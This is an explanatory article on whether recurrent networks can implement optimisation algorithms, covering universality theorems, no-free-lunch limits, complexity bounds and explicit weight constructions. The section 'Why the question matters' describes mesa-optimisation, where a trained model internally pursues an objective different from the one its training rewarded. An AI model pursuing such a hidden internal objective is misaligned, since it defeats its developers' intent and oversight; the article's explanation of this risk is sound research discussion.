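# Can a recurrent neural network implement a general optimisation algorithm? What the universality results show

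## What would it mean for a recurrent network to implement an optimisation algorithm?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. An optimisation algorithm, or optimiser, searches a set of candidates for one that scores well on an objective. For example, it might search delivery routes for one with a low cost. A recurrent network repeatedly applies one fixed rule to its own state, and many optimisers do the same to their current best guess. Whether a recurrent network can therefore be an optimiser depends on what "can" and "be" mean, and some of the disagreement in the literature comes from leaving them vague.

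### The two update rules

The simplest recurrent network computes its next state as follows:

h(t+1) = s(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here t counts the steps. The state h(t) is a list of numbers, one for each unit (or "neuron") of the network, and x(t) is the list of input numbers at step t. The matrix W sets how strongly each unit's present value affects each unit's next value, and the matrix U does the same for the inputs. The list b contains a constant to add to each result. The simple function s is applied to each number separately; a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W, U and b are the network's weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this design a simple recurrent network and note that the weight matrices stay the same across time while the state takes a new value at each step. The course notes *Recurrent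 Neural Networks* (2024) also count the starting state among the network's adjustable numbers. More elaborate designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), use a longer equation but still reuse the same weights at every step.

Gradient descent, the best-known optimiser for smooth objectives, also fits on one line:

x(t+1) = x(t) − (step size) × (gradient of f at x(t))

Here x(t) stands for the current candidate, as is customary in the optimisation literature, and not for a network's input. The algorithm tries to make the value of the objective function f small. The gradient of f lists how steeply f rises as each number in x increases, so subtracting the gradient moves the candidate downhill, and the step size sets how far. In *Algorithms for unconstrained minimization*, Davenport and Romberg (2026) use the same outline for every general-purpose algorithm in their course: it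 starts from a guess, computes a direction and a step size, moves, and repeats until the guesses settle. Gradient descent takes the steepest downhill direction. Momentum methods add part of the previous move. Newton's method also uses the curvature of f, which takes more computation per step but usually needs far fewer steps.

Gradient descent on a simple function can itself be a recurrent network. Let f(x) = (x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3. Its gradient is 2(x − 3), so with a step size of 0.1 gradient descent becomes x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.6. Starting from 0, it produces 0.6, 1.08, 1.464 and so on, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 at each step. (With a step size above 1, each step would overshoot 3 and end up farther away.) The same rule describes a recurrent network with one unit and no input, where W is 0.8, b is 0.6 and s leaves its number unchanged.

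The match is this easy only because the gradient of a quadratic function is linear. Other objectives have gradients of almost any shape, whereas the network's rule consists of weighted sums followed by s, so the general resemblance between the two rules proves little. A network can implement an optimiser only if its update can compute or approximate everything that the optimiser's update computes. Its state must also have room for everything the optimiser carries from one step to the next, which for a momentum method includes the previous move as well as the current candidate.

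Gradient descent is also the method usually used to set a recurrent network's weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network over example sequences, works backwards through the steps to compute how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. After training, the weights stay constant and only the state changes. The question of whether a network implements an optimiser is about this later phase. In the example above, the number that descends towards 3 is the network's state, while the weights stay fixed.

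### Existence, learnability and particular networks

"Recurrent networks can implement gradient descent" might mean that some setting of the weights runs the algorithm, whether or not anyone would ever find it. It might also mean that a stated training method finds such a setting with feasible amounts of data and computation, or that a particular network's current weights run the algorithm. These claims need different evidence. The first can be proved by writing down suitable weights and checking them. The second requires training runs or a theorem about training, and the third requires examining the network in question. If a trained network does run an optimiser, then suitable weights exist and training has found them at least once. But a proof that suitable weights exist does not show what training will produce.

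The universality theorems prove that networks with certain abilities exist. Universal approximation theorems prove that, for any function in a stated class, some network of a given kind approximates it as closely as desired. Turing-completeness theorems prove that recurrent networks, given unlimited memory and time, can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and so run any computer program.

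Some papers in this tradition note that proving a network exists does not show that training will find it. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a network exists that can express any combination of Betti numbers, which count the holes of each dimension in a shape. It adds that the proof does not show that gradient descent consistently reaches such a network, and that a network can typically learn fewer functions from a given starting point than it can express.

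A dispute about Transformers, the non-recurrent design behind most large language models, shows the problem with conflating these claims. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay constant, an ability known as in-context learning. Several researchers constructed Transformer weights that carry out gradient descent on such examples, and some later work equated in-context learning in real language models with gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the existence of such weights is little evidence about the weights that ordinary training produces. At the size of LLaMa-7B, one of the constructions would need two of its weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are much less sparse. They also noted that gradient descent on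 a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models' answers change when the examples are reordered.

The argument from order is good against full-batch gradient descent but weaker against optimisers that take examples one at a time, since their results can also depend on order. Shen and colleagues concluded only that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) first constructed weights with which a simplified Transformer performs a step of gradient descent on a squared prediction error, then looked in trained Transformers for a feature that the construction requires. The construction works only if each position in the sequence holds both the current and the previous observation. They trained Transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences,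 without building in that arrangement, and found that a simple linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Claims about what trained networks implement need this kind of evidence, though here it comes from synthetic data and from models much simpler to analyse than a commercial language model.

A readout of this sort does not establish that the network uses the quantity being read. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an outside observer can recover the logical "and" of any two inputs even from a single suitable random layer. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the internal numbers and observing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* with a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

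### Matching the answers and carrying out the steps

Suppose someone solves a million optimisation problems, stores each one with its solution in a table, and builds a network that looks up the right row. The network gives the same answers as a perfect optimiser on those problems, but it does so without searching for solutions, and it has no answer for any problem outside the table.

Tables also become impossibly large even for small problems. It takes 110 numbers to specify a function of the form ‖Aθ − y‖², where A is a 10-by-10 matrix, y is a list of ten numbers and θ is the candidate. Even if each number could take only ten values, a complete table would need 10¹¹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a network gives good answers across a wide family of new problems, that is strong evidence that it isn't using a lookup table. It is much weaker evidence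 for any one algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct formula can all reach the same minimum. For example, a network could minimise (x − 3)² by outputting 3 immediately, without performing gradient descent.

Carrying out an optimiser's steps is a stricter standard than matching its answers. It requires a fixed translation from the network's states to the optimiser's candidate solutions, so that each network update, or each block of a few updates, corresponds to one step of the optimiser. The translation has to be simple, because a complex one could do the optimisation itself. If a network meets this standard, its intermediate states are partial solutions, and it should respond to a larger step size or a few extra steps as the algorithm would. Matching answers may be enough for a user who only wants the minimum, but anyone who wants to predict what the network will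 do on unfamiliar problems has reason to care about the steps.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also define an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Their counterexample is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its human designer did the search for a good shape. The definition also excludes the lookup table. It does not require gradient descent, so a network could qualify by running a search procedure that nobody has yet described.

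### Where the objective sits

The one-unit network above has its objective built into its weights. The value of b is 0.6 because the target is 3, and someone would have to change b to make the network settle on 5. Such a network solves only one problem, whereas a general optimiser needs to receive its objective as an input.

If the network receives the target c as input, the rule becomes x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2c, and the same weights now find the minimum of (x − c)² for every c. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used a similar arrangement, but with the gradient as the input. An ordinary program computes the gradient of the objective at the current candidate and passes it to a small LSTM, which outputs the change to make. A separate copy of the LSTM handles each number in the candidate; all the copies have the same weights,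 but each has its own state. The candidate is stored outside the network, and the state serves as a memory of earlier gradients, much like momentum. The network therefore never has to work out the gradient of an unfamiliar function, which is the hardest part of the job.

The objective can also come from data. Suppose the one-unit network receives a stream of noisy measurements instead of a fixed c. Each update is then a gradient step on the squared distance to the latest measurement, and the state stays near the average of the measurements. The weights are the same as in the previous case, but the inputs now represent examples to fit rather than a description of the problem.

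Some modern recurrent layers for language models work this way on a larger scale. In one of them, DeltaNet, the state is a matrix Φ. Each input supplies a pair of lists, a key k and a value v, and the layer tries to make Φk close to v. A gradient step on the error ½‖v − Φk‖², with step size β, changes the state as follows:

Φ(t) = Φ(t−1) + β (v − Φ(t−1) k) kᵀ

Multiplying by kᵀ, the key written as a row, spreads the correction over the matrix. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that this gradient step is exactly DeltaNet's update. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced the single step with a complete solution. At every point in the sequence, their layer runs a standard solver to find the Φ that best fits all the pairs so far, with less weight on older ones. The language models they trained with this layer, at sizes up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than earlier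 recurrent models. In both designs the engineers built the optimiser in, and training only shaped the problem it solves, for instance by setting how the layer turns words into keys and values. The results therefore show that optimisers can run usefully inside recurrent networks, but leave open whether training would find one unaided.

### Why the question matters

For machine learning, the practical question is whether training can discover update rules that people now design by hand. A rule found this way is called a learned optimiser, and training it on many tasks is called meta-training. Meta-training now takes much less computation than it did. *Celo2* (2026) describes an update rule that took 4.5 hours to meta-train on a graphics processor and then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those in its meta-training. An earlier learned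 optimiser, VeLO, needed 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips and failed to generalise to tasks beyond 600 million parameters.

AI safety researchers are concerned with optimisers that arise unintentionally. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that trains a model the base optimiser and the criterion it uses the base objective. If the trained model itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, the model is a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. The learned optimisers in the previous paragraph are different because engineers train them to optimise. A mesa-optimiser arises when training on some other task produces a model that optimises because doing so helps with that task. Programmers choose only the base objective, so the mesa-objective may differ from it, and the model could then competently pursue something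 other than what its training rewarded. Whether a model is a mesa-optimiser depends on its weights and the steps it carries out, so neither an existence proof nor a record of good answers can settle the question.

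## How general can any optimisation algorithm be?

A recurrent network runs on a computer, so any limit on optimisation by computers also applies to recurrent networks. Some limits concern how many times an algorithm must evaluate the objective. Others concern how much computation it needs when it already has a complete description of the objective, or whether any algorithm could solve the problem at all. Ignoring these limits can lead us to expect more generality from networks than any algorithm has.

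### No free lunch

Many optimisers learn about the objective only by evaluating it at one candidate after another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions, with every function weighted equally. They assumed a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values. The algorithm chooses each new candidate based on the earlier candidates and their values, and never evaluates any candidate twice. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the values found, such as the lowest value after ten evaluations, so computing time does not count.

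A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1. There are eight possible functions. An algorithm that starts with A finds a 1 immediately in four of them. Of the other four, two have a 1 at B and two have a 1 at C, so either choice for the second evaluation succeeds in two. Every search order has therefore found a 1 in six of the eight functions after two evaluations. No rule for choosing the second candidate can do better, because each value at A occurs equally often with every combination of values at B and C.

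The same reasoning applies to sets of any size. If all functions count equally, the values found so far carry no information about the rest. Wolpert and Macready point out that hill climbing is then no better at finding a maximum than an algorithm that always moves downhill. A recurrent network that receives each value and outputs the next candidate is also a search algorithm, so no setting of its weights beats random search on average over all functions.

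The usual objection is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. Nearly all functions on a large set have no pattern in their values, whereas in a real problem such as delivery routing, two routes that differ by one swap usually have similar lengths. Wolpert and Macready agree, but they reply that structure justifies a particular algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and the algorithm reflects it. Knowing only that some structure exists is no reason to prefer hill climbing to its opposite.

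Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, start from a sharper version of the theorem. If all functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds for that set exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for every function in the set, it also contains every function that results from reshuffling the same values among the candidates. In the example above, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions qualify. One that does not is the set of functions whose value never falls from A to B to C: 000, 001, 011 and 111. An algorithm that evaluates C first finds a 1 in three of these four functions after one evaluation, while one that evaluates A and then B finds a 1 in only two of them after both evaluations.

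With eight candidates instead of three, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 511 sets of functions that are closed under permutation, out of about 10⁷⁷. This count is weaker evidence than it looks because it treats every set of functions as equally likely, much as the original theorem treats every function. Their argument from neighbourhoods is better. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbours, and moving to a neighbour does not take the objective from its lowest value to its highest. Some permutation would put those two values on neighbouring candidates, so a set of functions that obey this limit is not closed under permutation.

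Assuming only that some computer program generates the objective helps an optimiser little. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, so simpler functions count for more. Some algorithms then beat others on average, but the paper proves that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm does much better than random search. For example, a short program can describe a function that is 0 everywhere except at one candidate, but the zeros give almost no clue to where the exception lies. A good optimiser therefore needs more specific assumptions than a general preference for simplicity.

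### Smooth functions and convex functions

Limiting a function's steepness is a more specific assumption, but it is still not enough when there are many variables. Suppose each candidate is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so the candidates fill a d-dimensional cube. A function f on this cube is Lipschitz with constant L if changing every number by at most δ changes f by at most Lδ. In the worst case, an algorithm needs about (L/2e)^d evaluations to guarantee a value within e of the minimum.

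To see why, divide the cube into (L/2e)^d small cubes with sides of length 2e/L. Evaluating f at the centre of each small cube is enough, because every candidate differs from the nearest centre by at most e/L in each number, so its value can be at most e lower. If an algorithm makes fewer evaluations, at least one small cube has no evaluated point inside it. Suppose every evaluation returns 0. The function could still fall from 0 at the walls of that cube to −e at its centre without exceeding the limit on steepness, and the algorithm would get the same results. Gradients would not help, because they would also be zero at every evaluated point.

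With L = 2 and e = 0.01, each side of the cube has 100 divisions. Two variables require 10,000 evaluations and ten variables require 10²⁰, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion evaluations per second. This limit applies to guarantees, so an algorithm may find a very good candidate much sooner, but it cannot then prove that no better one exists.

Convex functions are far easier to optimise. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with the inside of a bowl. Every local minimum is then a global minimum. No candidate on the uphill side of a point can have a lower value than that point, so an algorithm can use the gradient there to discard that side and continue with the rest. If it always evaluates the centre of gravity of the remaining region, each step removes more than 36% of the volume. For a convex function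 with the same L, e and d, about 120 evaluations of the function and its gradient are enough, instead of 10²⁰. The number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to d, whereas the general Lipschitz bound grows exponentially. Computing the centre of gravity is slow, however, so practical methods use substitutes.

### Problems with a complete description

In many problems the objective is fully known and the only difficulty is computation. A route planner, for example, may have a full table of distances. The obvious method is to check every candidate, but there are usually too many. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, recalls how Jack Edmonds faced this in 1965 with maximum matching, the problem of finding the largest set of connections in a network such that no two share an endpoint. Listing every matching would work, but their number grows exponentially with the size of the network.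 Edmonds found a method whose running time grows only polynomially.

Linear programming is a broader class of problems with efficient methods. The goal is to minimise or maximise a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums. One example is finding the cheapest set of shipments that stays within each warehouse's stock. George Dantzig invented the simplex method to solve these problems while working for the US Air Force. The method is still among the most widely used tools for logistics and supply chains, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

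Mathematicians have long known that computers can solve every linear program in polynomial time. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the bound for the classic ellipsoid method allows more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of digits. Koh, Natura and colleagues already had one for linear programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, of the table of constraints. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released one for all linear programs, among several AI-driven results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*.

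OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day. The allowed candidates of a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the textbook simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The disproof shows that even the shortest path between two corners can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem, so the textbook method cannot run in polynomial time on every problem. The disproof has little effect in practice. According to an AI model's reading of the proof, relayed by Huiberts, the smallest such solid has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Simplex software also departs from the textbook method, for example by shifting the constraints slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

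A small change to the class can make the problem much harder. Linear programming becomes NP-hard if the variables must be whole numbers, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, is also NP-hard. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow expects that none does. A proof of this would also have to show that no set of neural network weights solves such a problem efficiently.

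NP-hard problems do not necessarily take exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. For formulas built from clauses of a fixed maximum length, its running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c, though still faster than any polynomial. NP-hardness also concerns the hardest cases. As Fortnow notes, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

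### Searching through all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin described an algorithm, universal search, that is in one sense as fast as any other for problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of k bits about 2^(−k) of the computing time. It checks each candidate answer the programs output and stops at the first correct one. If some program of k bits solves the problem in T steps, universal search needs about 2^k × T steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^k depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so universal search matches the fastest program up to a constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is.

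The constant makes the method useless in practice. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of ordinary text, gives a factor of 2^1000, or roughly 10³⁰¹. Universal search also requires care with optimisation problems, because checking that a tour is shorter than 500 kilometres is easy, but checking that no shorter tour exists is hard. One can search for a tour below 500 kilometres, then below 490, and so on, but if no tour is short enough, the search runs forever without establishing that none exists.

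For some families of problems, this defect cannot be removed. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For any such equation p = 0, the minimum of p² over the whole numbers is 0 if the equation has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. An algorithm that could minimise every function of this form could therefore decide every such equation, so no such algorithm exists. The proof requires infinitely many candidates. If each variable has a fixed number of bits, trying every candidate eventually gives the answer, but ten 64-bit variables give 2^640 candidates.

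### A scale of generality

At the bottom of the scale is a network that solves a single problem, such as the one-unit network that settles on 3.

A network at the next level solves a class of problems, such as minimising (x − c)² for every c, or all linear programs up to a certain size. Most useful optimisers belong at this level, including learned optimisers, which specialise in problems like those in their meta-training. Calling such a network general means little unless we also specify the class, the accuracy and the number of steps it may take.

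At the most general level, a network can run any program, including any optimiser that anyone could write, such as universal search. But someone has to supply the program, and the network will optimise no better than that program does.

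## How can an optimiser be written into a recurrent network's weights?

For a simple optimiser, supplying the program means choosing the weights so that the network's update is the same as the algorithm's. A function of two variables shows how this works:

f(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx

Here A is a matrix with 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b = (1, 4) belongs to the objective, not to the network. Written out, the function is ½x₁² + 2x₂² − x₁ − 4x₂. Its lowest value is −2.5, at (1, 1), and it curves four times as sharply along x₂ as along x₁. The gradient is Ax − b, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives:

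x₁(t+1) = 0.8 x₁(t) + 0.2

x₂(t+1) = 0.2 x₂(t) + 0.8

This is a two-unit version of the network that settles on 3. The same method works for any A. The weight matrix W is the identity matrix minus the step size times A, and the added constants are the step size times b. Non-zero off-diagonal entries of A become connections between units.

| Step | x₁ (step size 0.2) | x₂ (step size 0.2) | f(x) (step size 0.2) | x₁ (step size 0.6) | x₂ (step size 0.6) |
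|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | −2.100 | 0.600 | 2.400 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.960 | −2.292 | 0.840 | −0.960 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.992 | −2.369 | 0.936 | 3.744 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 1.000 | −2.446 | 0.990 | 6.378 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 1.000 | −2.494 | 1.000 | −27.9 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 1.000 | −2.500 | 1.000 | −835.7 |

With a step size of 0.6, the second unit's weight becomes 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4. Each step then moves x₂ past its target and leaves it 40% farther away. Gradient descent converges here only if the step size is below 0.5.

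The network could also use a separate step size for each unit. With a step size of 1 for the first unit and 0.25 for the second, W is all zeros, the constants are (1, 1), and the network reaches the minimum in one step. This is Newton's method, but the constants are themselves the minimum, so the problem has to be solved before the weights can be written.

Many recurrent networks use ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It would erase any negative entry in the candidate. Petrov, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, get around this by storing each number as the difference between two non-negative ones. For x₁ = p − q, the update becomes:

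p(t+1) = ReLU(0.8 p(t) − 0.8 q(t) + 0.2)

q(t+1) = ReLU(−0.8 p(t) + 0.8 q(t) − 0.2)

If x₁ is −2, then p is 0 and q is 2. Their next values are 0 and 1.4, so x₁ becomes −1.4, as it does under the original rule. The network uses twice as many units but loses no accuracy.

### Constraints, momentum and sparse solutions

ReLU is useful when candidates must not be negative. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed candidate. If the only constraints are that x₁ and x₂ must be at least 0, that move sets any negative entries to zero, which is what ReLU does. The whole step is therefore exactly one update of a simple ReLU network.

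Suppose b changes to (1, −4), which moves the unconstrained minimum to (1, −1). From (3, 6), the network goes to (2.6, 0.4) and then to (2.28, 0). After that, x₂ stays at 0 while x₁ continues towards 1, so the network approaches (1, 0), the best allowed candidate.

A network can enforce a lower and an upper limit on each variable with two ReLUs per variable. More complicated constraints are harder to enforce, because finding the nearest point in an arbitrary many-sided region is itself an optimisation problem. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) uses a separate iterative method to keep a network's adjustments within such a region.

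Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which uses momentum, extrapolates from the last two candidates and takes a gradient step from the extrapolated point. The network therefore needs a second set of units that copy the current candidate, so that it is still available one step later. With the standard settings that Martin and colleagues give, the step size for the example is 0.25, the extrapolation adds a third of the last move, and the rule for x₁ is:

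x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) − 0.25 x₁(t−1) + 0.25

Starting from 0, this leaves an error of 0.006 after ten steps, compared with 0.056 for plain gradient descent at the same step size. Raising the step size to 0.4 reduces plain gradient descent's error to 0.006 too, so momentum helps little here, but it helps much more when the curvatures differ more. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 90 steps with momentum and about 350 without, even at the best step size.

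Momentum also narrows the range of step sizes guaranteed to be stable. *Understanding Deep Architectures with Reasoning Layer* (Chen, Reisinger and colleagues, 2020) gives these ranges for quadratic functions. In the example, they extend to 0.4 for gradient descent and about 0.31 for Nesterov's method.

The goal in a sparse problem is to find a candidate x that fits some data with few non-zero entries. For example, x may describe an image y as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary D. The usual objective is ½‖y − Dx‖² plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, where λ sets the penalty for non-zero entries.

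The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) takes a gradient step on the first part. It then applies a soft threshold, which moves every entry towards zero by θ, the step size times λ, and stops at zero. Two ReLUs do this for an entry z:

ReLU(z − θ) − ReLU(−z − θ)

Adding this penalty to the original example, with λ = 2 and a step size of 0.2, gives θ = 0.4. From (0, 0), the gradient step gives (0.2, 0.8), and the threshold reduces this to (0, 0.4). x₁ then stays at exactly 0, while x₂ rises to 0.48, then 0.496, and converges to 0.5. In the dictionary problem, the network receives y as input at every step, and its weights contain D.

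In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun stopped ISTA after a fixed number of steps and trained its matrices and thresholds to give good answers by that point. Writing an algorithm's steps as successive layers and training them is now called unrolling. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PDHG-Unrolled Learning-to-Optimize Method for Large-Scale Linear Programming*, note that the design suits sparse coding because the matrix D stays the same from one problem to the next. In most other families of problems, the matrix changes too.

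### When the matrix is an input

A network that received both A and b as inputs could minimise many quadratic functions with the same weights. The vector b is easy to handle because the update only adds a multiple of it. But the update also multiplies A by the candidate, which is part of the network's state. In any fixed number of steps, a ReLU network can only approximate this product, and only within a bounded range, because the product's graph is curved and the network's graph is made of finitely many flat pieces.

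One method uses squares:

ax = ¼[(a + x)² − (a − x)²]

A layer of ReLUs can approximate the square function with short straight segments. If a is between 1 and 4 and x is between −2 and 2, using 25 segments for each square keeps the error in the product ax below 0.005 and takes about 50 units. Outside those ranges, the last segments continue as straight lines while the squares curve away, so the error grows without limit.

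Some other choices of s make the product exact. *Why ReLU?* (2026) gives an identity for computing xy from a few units that all apply the same non-linear polynomial. If the units square their input, the identity reduces to (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy.

Gates are a more common solution. A gate multiplies one computed number by another, and an LSTM uses gates to set how much of each stored number to keep. Gradient descent on ½ax² − bx with a step size of 0.2 has the same form:

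x(t+1) = (1 − 0.2a) x(t) + 0.2b

The gate keeps a fraction 1 − 0.2a of the state, which is 0.8 when a = 1 and 0.2 when a = 4, as in the original example. A standard LSTM passes its gate values through an S-shaped function, so it matches this rule only approximately unless the input is rescaled to compensate.

Petrov and colleagues created a programming language called LSRL (Linear State Recurrent Language) to study what different recurrent designs can do. Its compiler turns a program into the weights of a recurrent network. The program describes how to process one item of a sequence, using six operations: reading the input, taking weighted sums, applying ReLU, updating a state linearly, joining lists, and multiplying two lists entry by entry. Only the last operation requires a network with gates to run exactly. The group used LSRL to build networks with fixed weights that can approximate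 any continuous function when given a suitable input sequence.

LSRL restricts how a program can implement an optimiser, because a state's update cannot depend non-linearly on the state's own earlier value. A program can multiply A by the current candidate, but it cannot feed the result back into the state that holds the candidate, as gradient descent must. It can instead use a separate layer for each step, but the number of layers then limits the number of steps. LSTMs do not have this restriction, and neither does the DeltaNet layer, whose gradient step multiplies the state by the current key.

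Gates also make some programs more reliable, such as "if c is 1, return u; if c is 0, return v". Without gates, LSRL subtracts a large constant from the unwanted value so that ReLU removes it. This works only if c is exact. Suppose the constant is 1,000, u is 0, v is 0.5, and c is 0.001 when it should be 0. The network subtracts 1 from v and returns 0 instead of 0.5. With gates, it computes cu + (1 − c)v and returns 0.4995.

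Petrov and colleagues compiled two programs with several versions of this instruction and added random noise to the resulting weights. The gated versions tolerated the most noise. One program looked up sequences of symbols, and its original ReLU version got most symbols wrong even without noise because compilation introduced numerical errors. Compiling it with exact algebra fixed these errors. They argue that training is unlikely to find such fragile weights. This is plausible, but the experiment only added noise to compiled weights and did not test what training finds.

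Transformers can also multiply quantities from their input, using an operation called attention. In the construction of *Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (2024), each layer computes the matrix of a quadratic objective from a description of a network of wires and then takes a gradient step. A looped Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly to its own output, which makes it a recurrent network. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes looped Transformers that perform several steps of gradient descent, and *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) includes one that runs backpropagation for a two-layer network.

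### Why small errors can be harmless

One might expect an optimiser that repeats a slightly wrong step hundreds of times to drift far from the answer. But a good step also shrinks the errors from earlier steps. Suppose an exact step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 0.8, and the network's approximation adds an error of at most d:

distance(t+1) ≤ 0.8 × distance(t) + d

An error of d shrinks to 0.8d after one step, 0.64d after two, and so on. However long the network runs, the errors add up to at most d(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5d. Martin and colleagues use the same inequality to prove their main theorem.

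The 50-unit approximation of a product is therefore accurate enough for many problems. Suppose the network must minimise ½ax² − bx for any a between 1 and 4 and any b that puts the minimum between −1 and 1. The step size of 0.2 reduces an error of 0.005 in the product to 0.001, so the network ends up within about 0.005 of the minimum on every such problem. If x starts at 0, its distance from the minimum never exceeds 1, so x stays between −2 and 2, where the approximation holds.

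The bound depends heavily on how quickly the optimiser converges. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.99 instead of 0.8, the bound is 100d, and if the distance does not shrink, there is no bound. With the step size of 0.6 from the table, an error of 0.001 in x₂ grows to 0.84 after twenty steps. If the objective has several valleys, a tiny error near the ridge between two of them can also send the candidate into the wrong one.

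### Linear programs

Linear programs also need a matrix as input. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which Google's solver PDLP uses, keeps a candidate x and a list y with a price for each constraint. To minimise a cost cᵀx with Gx ≥ h and limits on each entry of x, it repeats two updates:

x(t+1) = clip(x(t) − τ(c − Gᵀy(t)))

y(t+1) = ReLU(y(t) + σ(h − G(2x(t+1) − x(t))))

Here τ and σ are step sizes, and clip moves each entry outside its limits to the nearest limit. While the candidate violates a constraint, that constraint's Lagrange multiplier rises, which pushes the candidate towards satisfying it.

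For example, suppose x costs 1 per unit, must be at least 1, and is limited to the range 0 to 3. With both step sizes at 0.5 and everything starting at 0, x stays at 0 for three steps while the price climbs to 1.5. The price now exceeds the cost, so x begins to rise. It overshoots 1, then settles there after smaller and smaller swings.

ReLUs can handle both the clipping and the prices, which leaves only the multiplication by G. Li and colleagues built this multiplication into the structure of their network, PDHG-Net, which receives G as input and multiplies by it as the algorithm does. The weights only combine several parallel versions of x and y. They prove that, with at least ten parallel versions, some setting of the weights reproduces any chosen number of PDHG steps exactly, on every linear program. The weights do not depend on the size of the program.

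A network like PDHG-Net needs a number of units proportional to 1/e to come within e of the best value, because PDHG itself converges at that rate. PDHG-Net has separate weights for each step, but PDHG repeats the same rule, so a recurrent version could reuse one set of weights. Using the output of a trained four-layer PDHG-Net as the starting point for PDLP made solving large problems up to three times as fast.

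### Tours and knapsacks

In 1985 John Hopfield and David Tank designed a recurrent network for the much harder travelling salesman problem. In a Hopfield network, the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. The weights determine a function called the energy, which the updates lower until the network reaches a local minimum.

Hopfield and Tank used one unit for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so ten cities require 100 units. A value near 1 means that the unit's city takes that position. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) explains how they constructed the energy. Three terms penalise invalid tours, such as those with a city in two positions or two cities in one position. A fourth adds up the distances between cities in neighbouring positions. The weights therefore contain the distances, so a new set of cities needs new weights.

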